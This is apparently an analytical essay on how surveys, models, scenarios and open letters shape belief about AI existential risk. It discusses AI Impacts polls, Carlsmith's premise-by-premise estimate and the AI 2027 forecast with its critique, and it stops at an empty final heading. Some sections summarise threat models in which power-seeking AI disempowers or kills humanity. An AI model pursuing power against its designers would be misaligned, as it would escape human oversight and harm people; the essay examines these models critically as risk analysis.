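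The mathematical model that Li and colleagues built from their medical data shows why agreement among experts matters. At each step, a non-expert's opinion becomes a weighted average of their own opinion and those of the people they follow, while experts never change their minds. If all the experts hold the same opinion and everyone is connected to at least one of them, directly or through other people, the whole network ends up agreeing with the experts. Displaying titles speeds this up. In one set of simulations, the time to reach agreement fell from 2,023 steps to 763 when a fifth of the experts began to show their title. If the experts disagree, the network is no longer guaranteed to reach agreement. For example, someone who gives equal weight to two experts whose opinions are 0 and 1, and listens to nobody else, settles at 0.5 however many titles the experts display.

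### Telling people what experts think about AI

Most people underestimate how widely climate scientists agree on a fact about the present. AI researchers, however, disagree about the probability of a future disaster, so a consensus message about their views has to report either a typical estimate or the share of researchers whose estimates exceed some threshold.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a rare attempt to see how the public responds to such a message. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, polled around 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven arguments, and then gave a second estimate. AI Impacts calls the poll small and scrappy and did not check it carefully for errors.

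In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The argument from expert opinion was the least effective, although the organisers note that people constantly use it in public to justify concern. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control were the most effective.

These rankings could easily be due to chance. With 500 people and eleven arguments, each argument had about 45 readers, of whom perhaps sixteen changed their estimate. One of the eleven was a control, which argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It ranked third for how compelling people found it and third from last for raising estimates. The answer format also mattered, as people who chose from a row of ranges gave much lower probabilities than those who did not.

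Counterarguments had a clearer effect. In the first round, each argument appeared with objections listed beneath it, and 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. Several of those who lowered it said they found the argument fairly compelling. Estimates rose overall in the second and fourth rounds, which left out the objections. AI Impacts thinks the objections caused the reversal. That is plausible, but the organization compared separate small rounds and did not assign the objections at random. If it is right, a public warning that includes the best objections could leave readers less worried than before, even if they find its argument fairly compelling.

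A reader's comment under the post offers an explanation for the failure of expert opinion. The argument gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts put on human extinction, but the median participant had already answered 11%. For most participants, then, deferring to the experts meant lowering their estimate. Suppose each person gives the experts' figure one-third of the weight and her own figure two-thirds:

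new estimate = (2 × own estimate + experts' estimate) ÷ 3

Under this rule, an estimate of 11% falls to 9% and an estimate of 2% rises to 3%, but fewer than half of the participants can have started below 5%. The rule would lower the average estimate from 24% to about 18%. Participants who trusted the experts completely would have moved furthest in the direction the argument's supporters did not want.

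The commenter also suspected that people state higher probabilities than they believe, because the world would look different if the typical person believed there was a one-in-nine chance of extinction. Either way, the fall would be a sign of deference. The 5% also referred to extinction alone, while participants had estimated the chance of extinction or disempowerment, so a participant could accept the experts' figure and have no reason to change her own. Randomly quoting 1%, 5%, 20% or 50% to different people would test the explanation directly.

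### Where the 5% and the 10% come from

The estimates that campaigners and journalists quote come mostly from surveys of researchers that AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), in the Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio, describes the newest survey, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses (10%). It analysed 1,580 of them after removing responses from people it had invited by mistake.

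Both 5% and 10% are quoted as the typical researcher's estimate of existential risk from AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reported the 2023 edition of the survey, found that the median depended on the wording. The median was 5% for the general question, which asked about AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 10% for a version that asked about humans being unable to control advanced AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the general question had 1,321 answers with a mean of 16.2%, and compares them with those of a far more worried audience at Harvard. A year after the 2023 edition, the median for the general question had also risen to 10%.

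| Figure | Whose estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Median AI author, 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment |
| 10% | Median AI author, 2023 | Inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment |
| 10% | Median AI author, late 2024 | AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment |
| 18.3% | Mean of AI authors, late 2024 | AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment |
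| Over 10% | One Anthropic researcher, 2026 | AI causes human extinction within ten years |

In 2023, respondents' median probability that a loss of control of AI would cause such a disaster was twice the median for AI advances causing one in any way. Losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause the disaster, so it cannot be more probable than the general outcome. Different respondents answered the two versions of the question, and mentioning a loss of control may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

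The last row is the personal estimate of Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, and is unrelated to the surveys. It appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). A reader who sees "10%" there and again in a survey report could think the survey confirms his estimate, although the two figures describe different outcomes over different periods. Speakers also leave out part of the survey question. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, told the broadcaster TVW that the median surveyed researcher sees something like a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". The question also covered outcomes in which people survive but are disempowered.

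A consensus message could raise or lower people's estimates depending on which summary of the researchers' answers it uses. Under the one-third rule above, a member of the public who starts at 11% would fall to 9% on hearing the 2023 median, stay close to 11% on hearing the 2024 median, and rise to about 13% on hearing the 2024 mean. A campaigner could also accurately report that 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance when the 2024 answers to all three wordings are combined, which may sound more alarming than any of the averages.

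### Objections to the surveys

The survey's response rate has fallen by about half since the first edition. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a rate of 21% and compared 406 respondents with 399 researchers who did not reply. The two groups were similar in citations, seniority, gender and country. The invitation did not mention the survey's subject, which made it harder for researchers to decide whether to take part based on their views about AI. But the two groups could still have held different opinions about AI, and the surveys are now well known enough for some researchers to recognise an invitation.

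If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely as the rest to respond in 2024, the survey overstated their share. They made up 51% of respondents, so the odds among respondents were 51 to 49. Halving the first number gives the odds among everyone invited, about 26 to 49, or 34%. That would change the headline from half of researchers to a third, which is still a large group. Bias could also run the other way. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws on. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader complains that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods.

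Other critics object to the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that asking researchers for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Portfolio mentions a separate study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, and only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, since someone can give a disaster a 10% chance and still worry more about harms she considers nearly certain. In the 2024 survey, 83% considered the spread of false information through AI a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

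The researchers' forecasts also vary greatly with the wording, even on a subject much closer to their work than human extinction. In 2024 they gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, they gave 2098. Differences in the definitions may explain some of the 56-year gap, but AI Impacts does not know why it is so large.

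Researchers' answers also vary widely around the medians. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers in the 2024 survey answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. He argues that outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus but that this field has none. Still, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and others found in 2023 that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. A layperson can therefore learn from the surveys that many researchers take the danger seriously, but not how probable they agree it is.

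### How far the public trusts AI scientists

The effect of a consensus message also depends on what the audience thinks of the experts. Dror Walter and colleagues surveyed thousands of Americans for the Annenberg Public Policy Center between 2023 and 2025 and found that AI scientists had a worse reputation than other scientists. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* gives the average scores out of 5, where higher is more favourable. Ranges cover surveys from different years.

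| Perception | AI scientists | Climate scientists | Scientists in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56–3.60 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.31 | 3.19–3.22 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.26–2.33 | 2.99 | 2.85–2.93 |

AI scientists scored lowest on unintended consequences, and their scores hardly changed between 2024 and 2025. Political ideology explained 31% of the variation in views of climate scientists but 2% to 7% for AI scientists, so warnings from AI researchers should meet less partisan resistance than warnings from climate researchers.

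People who distrust AI scientists may still take these warnings seriously. Someone who distrusts them because she thinks their work has dangerous side effects already agrees with part of the warning. She may doubt their reassurances more, or the motives of companies that warn about their own products. The public is also less optimistic about AI than experts are. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, which Portfolio cites, 56% of AI experts but 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. Telling the public what experts typically think about AI could therefore reassure people on balance.

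Public concern about AI has led to little visible action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, note that around 60% of people in various polls say they worry about losing control of AI. But online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after prominent expert statements and open letters, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until news reports in August 2025 linked a chatbot to a suicide. When the team tested messages on 1,063 people, existential risk was the least mobilising theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. The team wants campaigners to change their message. Its test compared themes, not speakers, so it cannot show whether a more trusted expert would have done better with the same warning. Search counts are also a poor measure of action, since people can vote for regulation without looking it up.

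## How equations, models and detail affect belief

Equations, a simulation and a long appendix can make a reader think better of a risk report, but not always for good reason. Some technical detail is decorative and gives no reason to believe the conclusion, so it shouldn't change a reader's estimate of the risk. Some belongs to a model that a person with the right training could check, perhaps by rerunning the code or questioning an assumption, and it should change the estimate only as much as the model's assumptions justify. A dated story in which each event leads to the next is easy for anyone to follow, but nobody can check much of it until the dates arrive, and each added step should make the whole story seem less likely to come true. Experiments show that readers often don't adjust their beliefs in these ways.

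### Irrelevant neuroscience and meaningless equations

In 2008 the psychologist Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate short explanations of psychological findings. Good explanations gave a mechanism, while bad ones only restated the finding. Some versions included a sentence of neuroscience that explained nothing. For example, one explanation was of the finding that people overestimate how many others know a fact they know themselves, and the added sentence attributed this to circuits in the frontal lobe.

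Weisberg's team tested 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts, and all three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and students, but not to the experts, who rated good explanations lower when they included it. The student group was small, but its result suggests that a little training in a subject may not stop readers from being swayed by irrelevant detail.

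Later work mostly supports the finding. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect among laypeople. In the paper's own online study of 430 people, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mainly among those with less expertise. But in a classroom version with 887 biology and biochemistry students, it seemed to lower ratings. On a scale from −2 to 2, a good explanation averaged 0.83 without the neuroscience and 0.28 with it. The students rated explanations of only one finding, and the results varied a lot from year to year.

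In studies, pictures of brains have been less persuasive than written descriptions of them. David McCabe and Alan Castel (2008) reported that people rated the reasoning in an article more highly when it came with a brain image than with a bar chart or no picture. Robert Michael and colleagues (2013) ran ten more experiments with nearly 2,000 people and found that brain images had little or no effect.

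The main evidence on equations is an experiment reported in *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012). Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that his new colleagues were too impressed by mathematics. He showed 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one on food sharing among foragers and one on the job prospects of former prisoners. One of the two abstracts, chosen at random, had an added sentence announcing a mathematical model, with an equation taken from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

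| Field of participant's degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The advantage was statistically significant for the humanities and social science group, for the "other" group and overall. Given the spread of the ratings, the true figure for the mathematics and science group could plausibly be anywhere from −6 to 3, which makes a large effect unlikely. For medicine the range is about −6 to 12, so the experiment does not show whether doctors resist meaningless equations. Experience of reading research did not reduce the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than a hundred research reports as among those who had read between ten and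 a hundred.

Eriksson did not test why the fields differed, and people who choose to study mathematics may differ in other ways from those who don't. Still, his results and Weisberg's both suggest that knowledge of the particular subject protects a reader. An economist might see through padding in the economic part of a report on AI and still be impressed by its notation for neural networks. By the same reasoning, preferring technical writing is not necessarily a weakness in people who can check it, such as the machine-learning researchers who preferred technical readings on AI safety.

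These experiments measured how satisfying or how good people found a text, which is closest to agreement. None measured how likely people thought a disaster was. Eriksson's equation also raised ratings by an average of less than five points out of a hundred, so ornament alone is unlikely to persuade a reader who finds a conclusion absurd.

### Stories with many steps

The probability that two things both happen can never be higher than the probability of either one. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) showed that people often break this rule, and called the error the conjunction fallacy. Their best-known problem describes Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. In one version, 85% of 142 students judged it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller.

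Another of their experiments is closer to a risk report. In 1982 they asked 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress to estimate probabilities for the following year. Some estimated the probability of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and others that of a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a break. The typical estimate was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for both, so adding a cause made the forecast seem more than three times as likely.

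No single analyst contradicted himself, because each saw only one version. Those who saw the forecast without the story about Poland may not have thought of a way for relations to collapse. If so, the story gave the others useful information, and any mistake they made was smaller than it looks. This is the best defence of scenario writing. In an interview for the podcast AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that one motive for writing a scenario was the lack of good ones that play events all the way through.

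A story can still mislead readers who treat how easy it is to follow as evidence that it will happen. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites research showing that people prefer longer explanations and explanations with more causes, but a forecast with more causes has more ways to fail. If a story has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has only a 35% chance. Readers need separate estimates for the story as written and for its ending by any route. Tversky and Kahneman found that asking for counts also helps. When they asked how many of 100 men had had a heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had had one, the share of people who mistakenly gave the second group a higher number fell from 65% to 25%.

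### Multiplying the steps of an argument

A writer can also break an argument into premises and put a probability on each. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first made public in 2021) for the claim that, by 2070, AI systems that pursue power against their designers' intentions will permanently disempower humanity. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

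| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than ones that do not but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 14% |
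| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%.

The layout lets a reader find where she disagrees. If she accepts every figure except the third, which she would put at 80%, her answer is about 10%. The layout also lets others examine the premises separately. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the premises as narrower claims and examines only some of them.

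But the six inputs are personal judgments, and multiplying them adds no evidence. Small changes to them also compound. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five figures and raising the last to 100% gives about 13%, while subtracting ten points from all six gives less than 2%. Two readers who each differ from the original figures by no more than ten points could therefore reach answers of which one is about eight times the other.

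Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages can also make a danger look too small. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 article in which the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, for a total of about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived five stages is stronger than he looked at the start, so the later probabilities should have been higher. People can set such probabilities too low because they find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier stages have happened and are reluctant to write down numbers close to 100%.

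The product also covers only one of the ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, as Carlsmith says. If the other ways together had an independent 3% chance, the total would be 1 − (0.949 × 0.97), or about 8%. So detail tends to make an outcome seem too likely when it takes the form of a vivid chain of events, but can make it seem too unlikely when it takes the form of a long list of conditions.

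### Very small probabilities and the collider debate

An exact figure can suggest that its author has left little room for error. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why this is a mistake when the figure is tiny. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives only the chance if its argument is sound. The reader wants the chance overall:

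P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the argument looks solid and the reader gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. Suppose she also thinks that, if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. Then:

P(harm) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The resulting estimate is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Ord and colleagues think a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is generous to the report. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny given to those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

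Their test case was the dispute over whether particle colliders could create a black hole, or a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more of itself. A key part of the safety case for a collider at Brookhaven, in New York, put the risk from strange matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation. It relied on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the stars. The argument took about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

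The experts had missed a gap in the safety case. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to notice if it had not survived. When they corrected for this, the danger looked smaller, and they estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year.

That outcome points to a weakness in how people might use the formula, because the result of 10⁻⁶ depends on a guess that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 if the argument is flawed. A flawed argument can still reach a true conclusion, and if the reader guesses one in a million instead, the total is only about 2 in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is the hardest number to estimate. The formula shows that the report's figure cannot settle the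 matter, but it doesn't supply a better one. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own reasoning. Even with a 90% chance that they are wrong, the estimate in their example would be about one in ten million, still a hundred times the report's.

Particle physicists continued to quote extreme figures. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research (2017)* reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main black-hole analysis for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support that number. His written analysis with Steven Giddings was much better protected against error, because all three of its arguments would have to fail, whereas one error can break a 30-step argument. It argued that black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would probably be unable to shed their electric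 charge, and that even stable, neutral ones would consume the Earth too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

The formula matters less for the larger estimates common in the AI debate, but it can still lower them. If a report gives an 80% chance of disaster, a reader who thinks its argument has a 30% chance of being sound, and who would otherwise put the danger at 5%, should arrive at (0.8 × 0.3) + (0.05 × 0.7), or 27.5%.

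### AI 2027 and its timelines model

*AI 2027* combined a story, a model and well-known names. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, through a small group called the AI Futures Project. In its month-by-month scenario, AI takes over AI research in 2027 and becomes far more capable than people, and in one of the two endings it kills everyone. Five research appendices and simulation code accompanied the story.

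The team drew on several other cues. *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, opened with Kokotajlo's track record, a 2021 essay on the next five years of AI that had turned out largely right. The team said that hundreds of people had reviewed the text, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's most eminent researchers, though some saw only parts of it. Bengio also recommended it publicly, while noting that nobody has a crystal ball. JD Vance, the US vice president, said in an interview that he had read it. Within weeks the website had almost a million visitors.

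The part that drew the most technical criticism was a forecast by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person. One of their two methods started from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete with a given success rate. For 80% success the figure was then about 15 minutes, and Lifland and Jurkovic took it to be doubling every 4.5 months. Each of them gave about 40% probability to a faster curve, in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Under that curve, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is finite:

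4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The table works out what this does to the forecast, using a working year of 2,000 hours and leaving out the model's further adjustments.

| Task length that counts as superhuman coding | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |
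| Any length, however great | No upper limit | Under 45 months |

The choice of curve mattered far more than how good the AI had to be. Lifland's standard was about 80 times as demanding as Jurkovic's, but with the faster curve it added only eight months.

### What the critic found

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), a long post, focuses on this problem. Titotal is the pen name of a computational physicist who claims no special expertise in AI and did the work in their spare time. A Reddit user had already changed the model's starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and found that its most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

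Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into theory, model and calculation, and titotal objected to something under each. The theory was that METR's measurements capture what makes a good AI researcher, which may be false. The model used a curve with little justification and made no allowance for uncertainty about the 10% figure. One argument for the curve, about the shrinking delay before companies release new systems, counted against it if it was valid at all. Titotal also fitted two curves to METR's eleven data points. Both fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one predicted infinitely long tasks and the other predicted tasks of a few months.

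For an ordinary reader, the most serious faults were mismatches between the published description and the calculation. The team's preferred method began by fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, to predict when AI would match the best humans. But the simulation never used that fit, only dates that the two forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland told titotal that the fit had "informed" those dates. Alexander and Kokotajlo also shared versions of a graph on the *AI 2027* website as the forecast's prediction, though it did not come from the model. The graph showed one recent system at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two oldest data points.

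Lifland and Kokotajlo replied on the day the post appeared. They accepted several of the faults, promised to correct them and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They agreed that the graph did not represent the model and dropped the argument about release delays. They did not accept the main conclusion. They thought that a forecaster has to estimate important factors even where data are missing, that their timelines forecast was still the best available, and that superhuman coders by 2027 remained a serious possibility. They first wrote that the critique would not move their median much, but later changed this to say that it plausibly would.

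Titotal's post had argued that a more complicated model is often worse when data are sparse, and titotal has the stronger case on this point. Running a guess through a simulation does not make it more reliable, and a reader who sees a probability curve may not realise how much of its shape came from guesses. But the alternative, extending METR's trend in a straight line, is also a judgment, since it assumes that nothing will speed progress up or slow it down. Lifland's defence supports publishing the model more than it supports trusting the model's dates.

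### How the forecast has fared

The team's forecasts moved later over the rest of 2025. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the dates by which each author thought there was a 50% chance that AI would be at least as good as top human experts at nearly all mental work.

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
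| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland attributes his July change partly to corrections to the timelines model, so the errors were not trivial. He had also never fully trusted the model, though he helped build it. When *AI 2027* appeared, the model's two methods gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030 because he allowed for the chance that the model was flawed or missing something. Ord and colleagues recommend this reasoning. Readers who took the model's output at face value were more confident in it than Lifland was.

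The direction then reversed when Kokotajlo moved his median for a related milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The milestone is an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over all its human programmers.

The team has also graded its own predictions. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable quantities had progressed at roughly 65% of the forecast pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The scenario predicted that the best system would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On METR's measure, progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that reached superhuman coding in March 2027, but at only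 0.66 times the pace of the faulty graph. Anyone who judged the forecast by the graph the team had shared would have marked it down for a prediction that did not come from the model.

A later assessment, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update (2026)*, raised the overall pace to between 70% and 90% of the predicted speed. The two grades are not directly comparable, because the later one left out some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had fallen short. The forecasters also chose the measures and graded their own predictions. Even so, by these grades, progress has run at two-thirds or more of the very fast pace predicted, which is faster than many sceptics would have expected. The grades cover the early part of the scenario, about revenue, computing power and coding. They are weak evidence about whether AI would go on to seize power, the part that makes the scenario a technical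 risk argument.

### Whether the detail hid errors or exposed them

Publishing the code allowed critics to find specific errors. If Kokotajlo's team had released only the story, a critic could have called 2027 too early but could not have shown that one curve was producing the early dates, or that the simulation never used a fit in the appendix. The team could also grade its predictions because they were numerical. The check depended little on status. Titotal, a pseudonymous physicist, read about 300 lines of code, and the people Titotal criticised paid for the result. Readers could check the critique too. Titotal had wrongly called one omission a falsehood, and withdrew the charge after finding the missing figures in a table.

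For most readers, though, the same detail hid the errors. Titotal's post came about eleven weeks after the scenario, when the hundreds of reviewers had finished and the website had already had its million visitors. Even running the code did not reveal every error. *The practical value of flawed models* came from someone who had run it and distrusted the fast curve enough to set its probability to about zero, but who had missed many of the faults that titotal described. Readers who knew only that code and appendices existed could tell that the forecast was checkable, but not whether anyone had checked it.

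In the discussion that followed, Lifland acknowledged that the write-up lacked a prominent statement of how much the forecast depended on the forecasters' own choices. He hesitated to add a warning because he thought it might lead people outside his circle to dismiss a forecast he considered informative. His worry was reasonable, but some of the forecast's authority with those readers may then have depended on their not knowing how it was made. Titotal suspects that *AI 2027* spread because it combined a gripping story with apparently rigorous research, and reports having seen people base life decisions on it. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving some readers the story alone and others the story with its appendices.

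The year in the title also obscured the forecasts that the authors had stated openly. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, or close to it, but their medians were later because they gave a lot of weight to much longer waits. When they published new estimates around the start of 2026, several newspapers compared the old most likely year with the new median and reported a large retreat, though Kokotajlo's median had moved by less than three years. Some also implied that the team had once been confident about 2027.

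## What signatures and famous endorsements show

Yoshua Bengio, who recommended *AI 2027*, has also signed three of the four best-known public statements about the dangers of AI. One was a request for a six-month pause, one a single sentence about human extinction, and one a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work. The description "signed a letter about AI risk" doesn't identify which of these he agreed to. To judge how much evidence a signature provides, readers need to know who wrote the text, whom they asked to sign, and what the signers thought they were agreeing to.

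### Who wrote the four statements

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published the earliest of the four in March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. According to FLI's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the heads of several campaign groups. The other signers first heard of it when FLI asked them to sign. The letter leaked before FLI was ready, and pranksters added false names to the list. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signers on 29 March, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

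Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, released a one-sentence, 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*. These executives had not signed the pause letter, which would have halted their work, and hardly any other heads of AI companies had. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* points out that the later text put more emphasis on existential risk but did not call for restrictions.

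FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, was open for the public to sign. Its page at one point showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from another campaign group's petition. The Center for AI Safety called the signers the broadest group ever to back an open letter on AI safety, with five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from left and right. *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, came only from employees of leading AI companies.

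| Statement | What signers asked for | Main signers | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Researchers, professors and executives | Let competing companies agree on safer ways to proceed |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Priority for reducing the risk of extinction from AI | AI researchers and heads of AI companies | Open up discussion of the most severe risks |
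| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | Scientists, public figures and the public | Show how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for international work on tools to control the pace of automated AI development | AI company employees | Give society the option to buy time |

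DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the preamble to the extinction statement, which explains that people can find it hard to voice concern about AI's most severe risks. FLI wanted its 2025 statement to create "common knowledge", meaning that people hold a view and know that others hold it too. A long list of prominent names serves that purpose even if the signers have no special insight into the danger. None of the organisers set out to show how probable a disaster is.

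### What signers of the pause letter meant

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec asked signers of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed 143 early signers, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none of the participants had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and some thought a pause was the wrong step. A large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter warned about. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi disagreed with almost every line, and Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs research at an AI institute, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

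People signed the letter because they thought AI development was moving too fast and wanted somebody to react. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought the letter made it somewhat easier for companies to justify being cautious. Alan Winfield wanted to reach regulators and doubted that a thousand signatures would make a difference on their own. Benjamin Rosman, a professor in South Africa, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, but that on balance its overall sentiment was close to his own.

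Rosman's approach is a sensible way to decide whether to sign, but it makes his signature hard to interpret because a reader can't tell which parts he weighed heavily. FLI accepted that not all signers agreed with it completely.

The study is a student paper without peer review, and about three-quarters of the people contacted did not take part. Signers with reservations may have been more willing to explain themselves, so we can't tell from the interviews what share of all signers doubted the letter's worst fears. Someone who doubted an apocalypse could also still think it possible. The typical AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5%, and someone with that estimate could fairly tell an interviewer that she does not expect it. But Vardi's case alone shows that an expert can sign a technical risk argument while rejecting most of it.

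### Vague texts and precise ones

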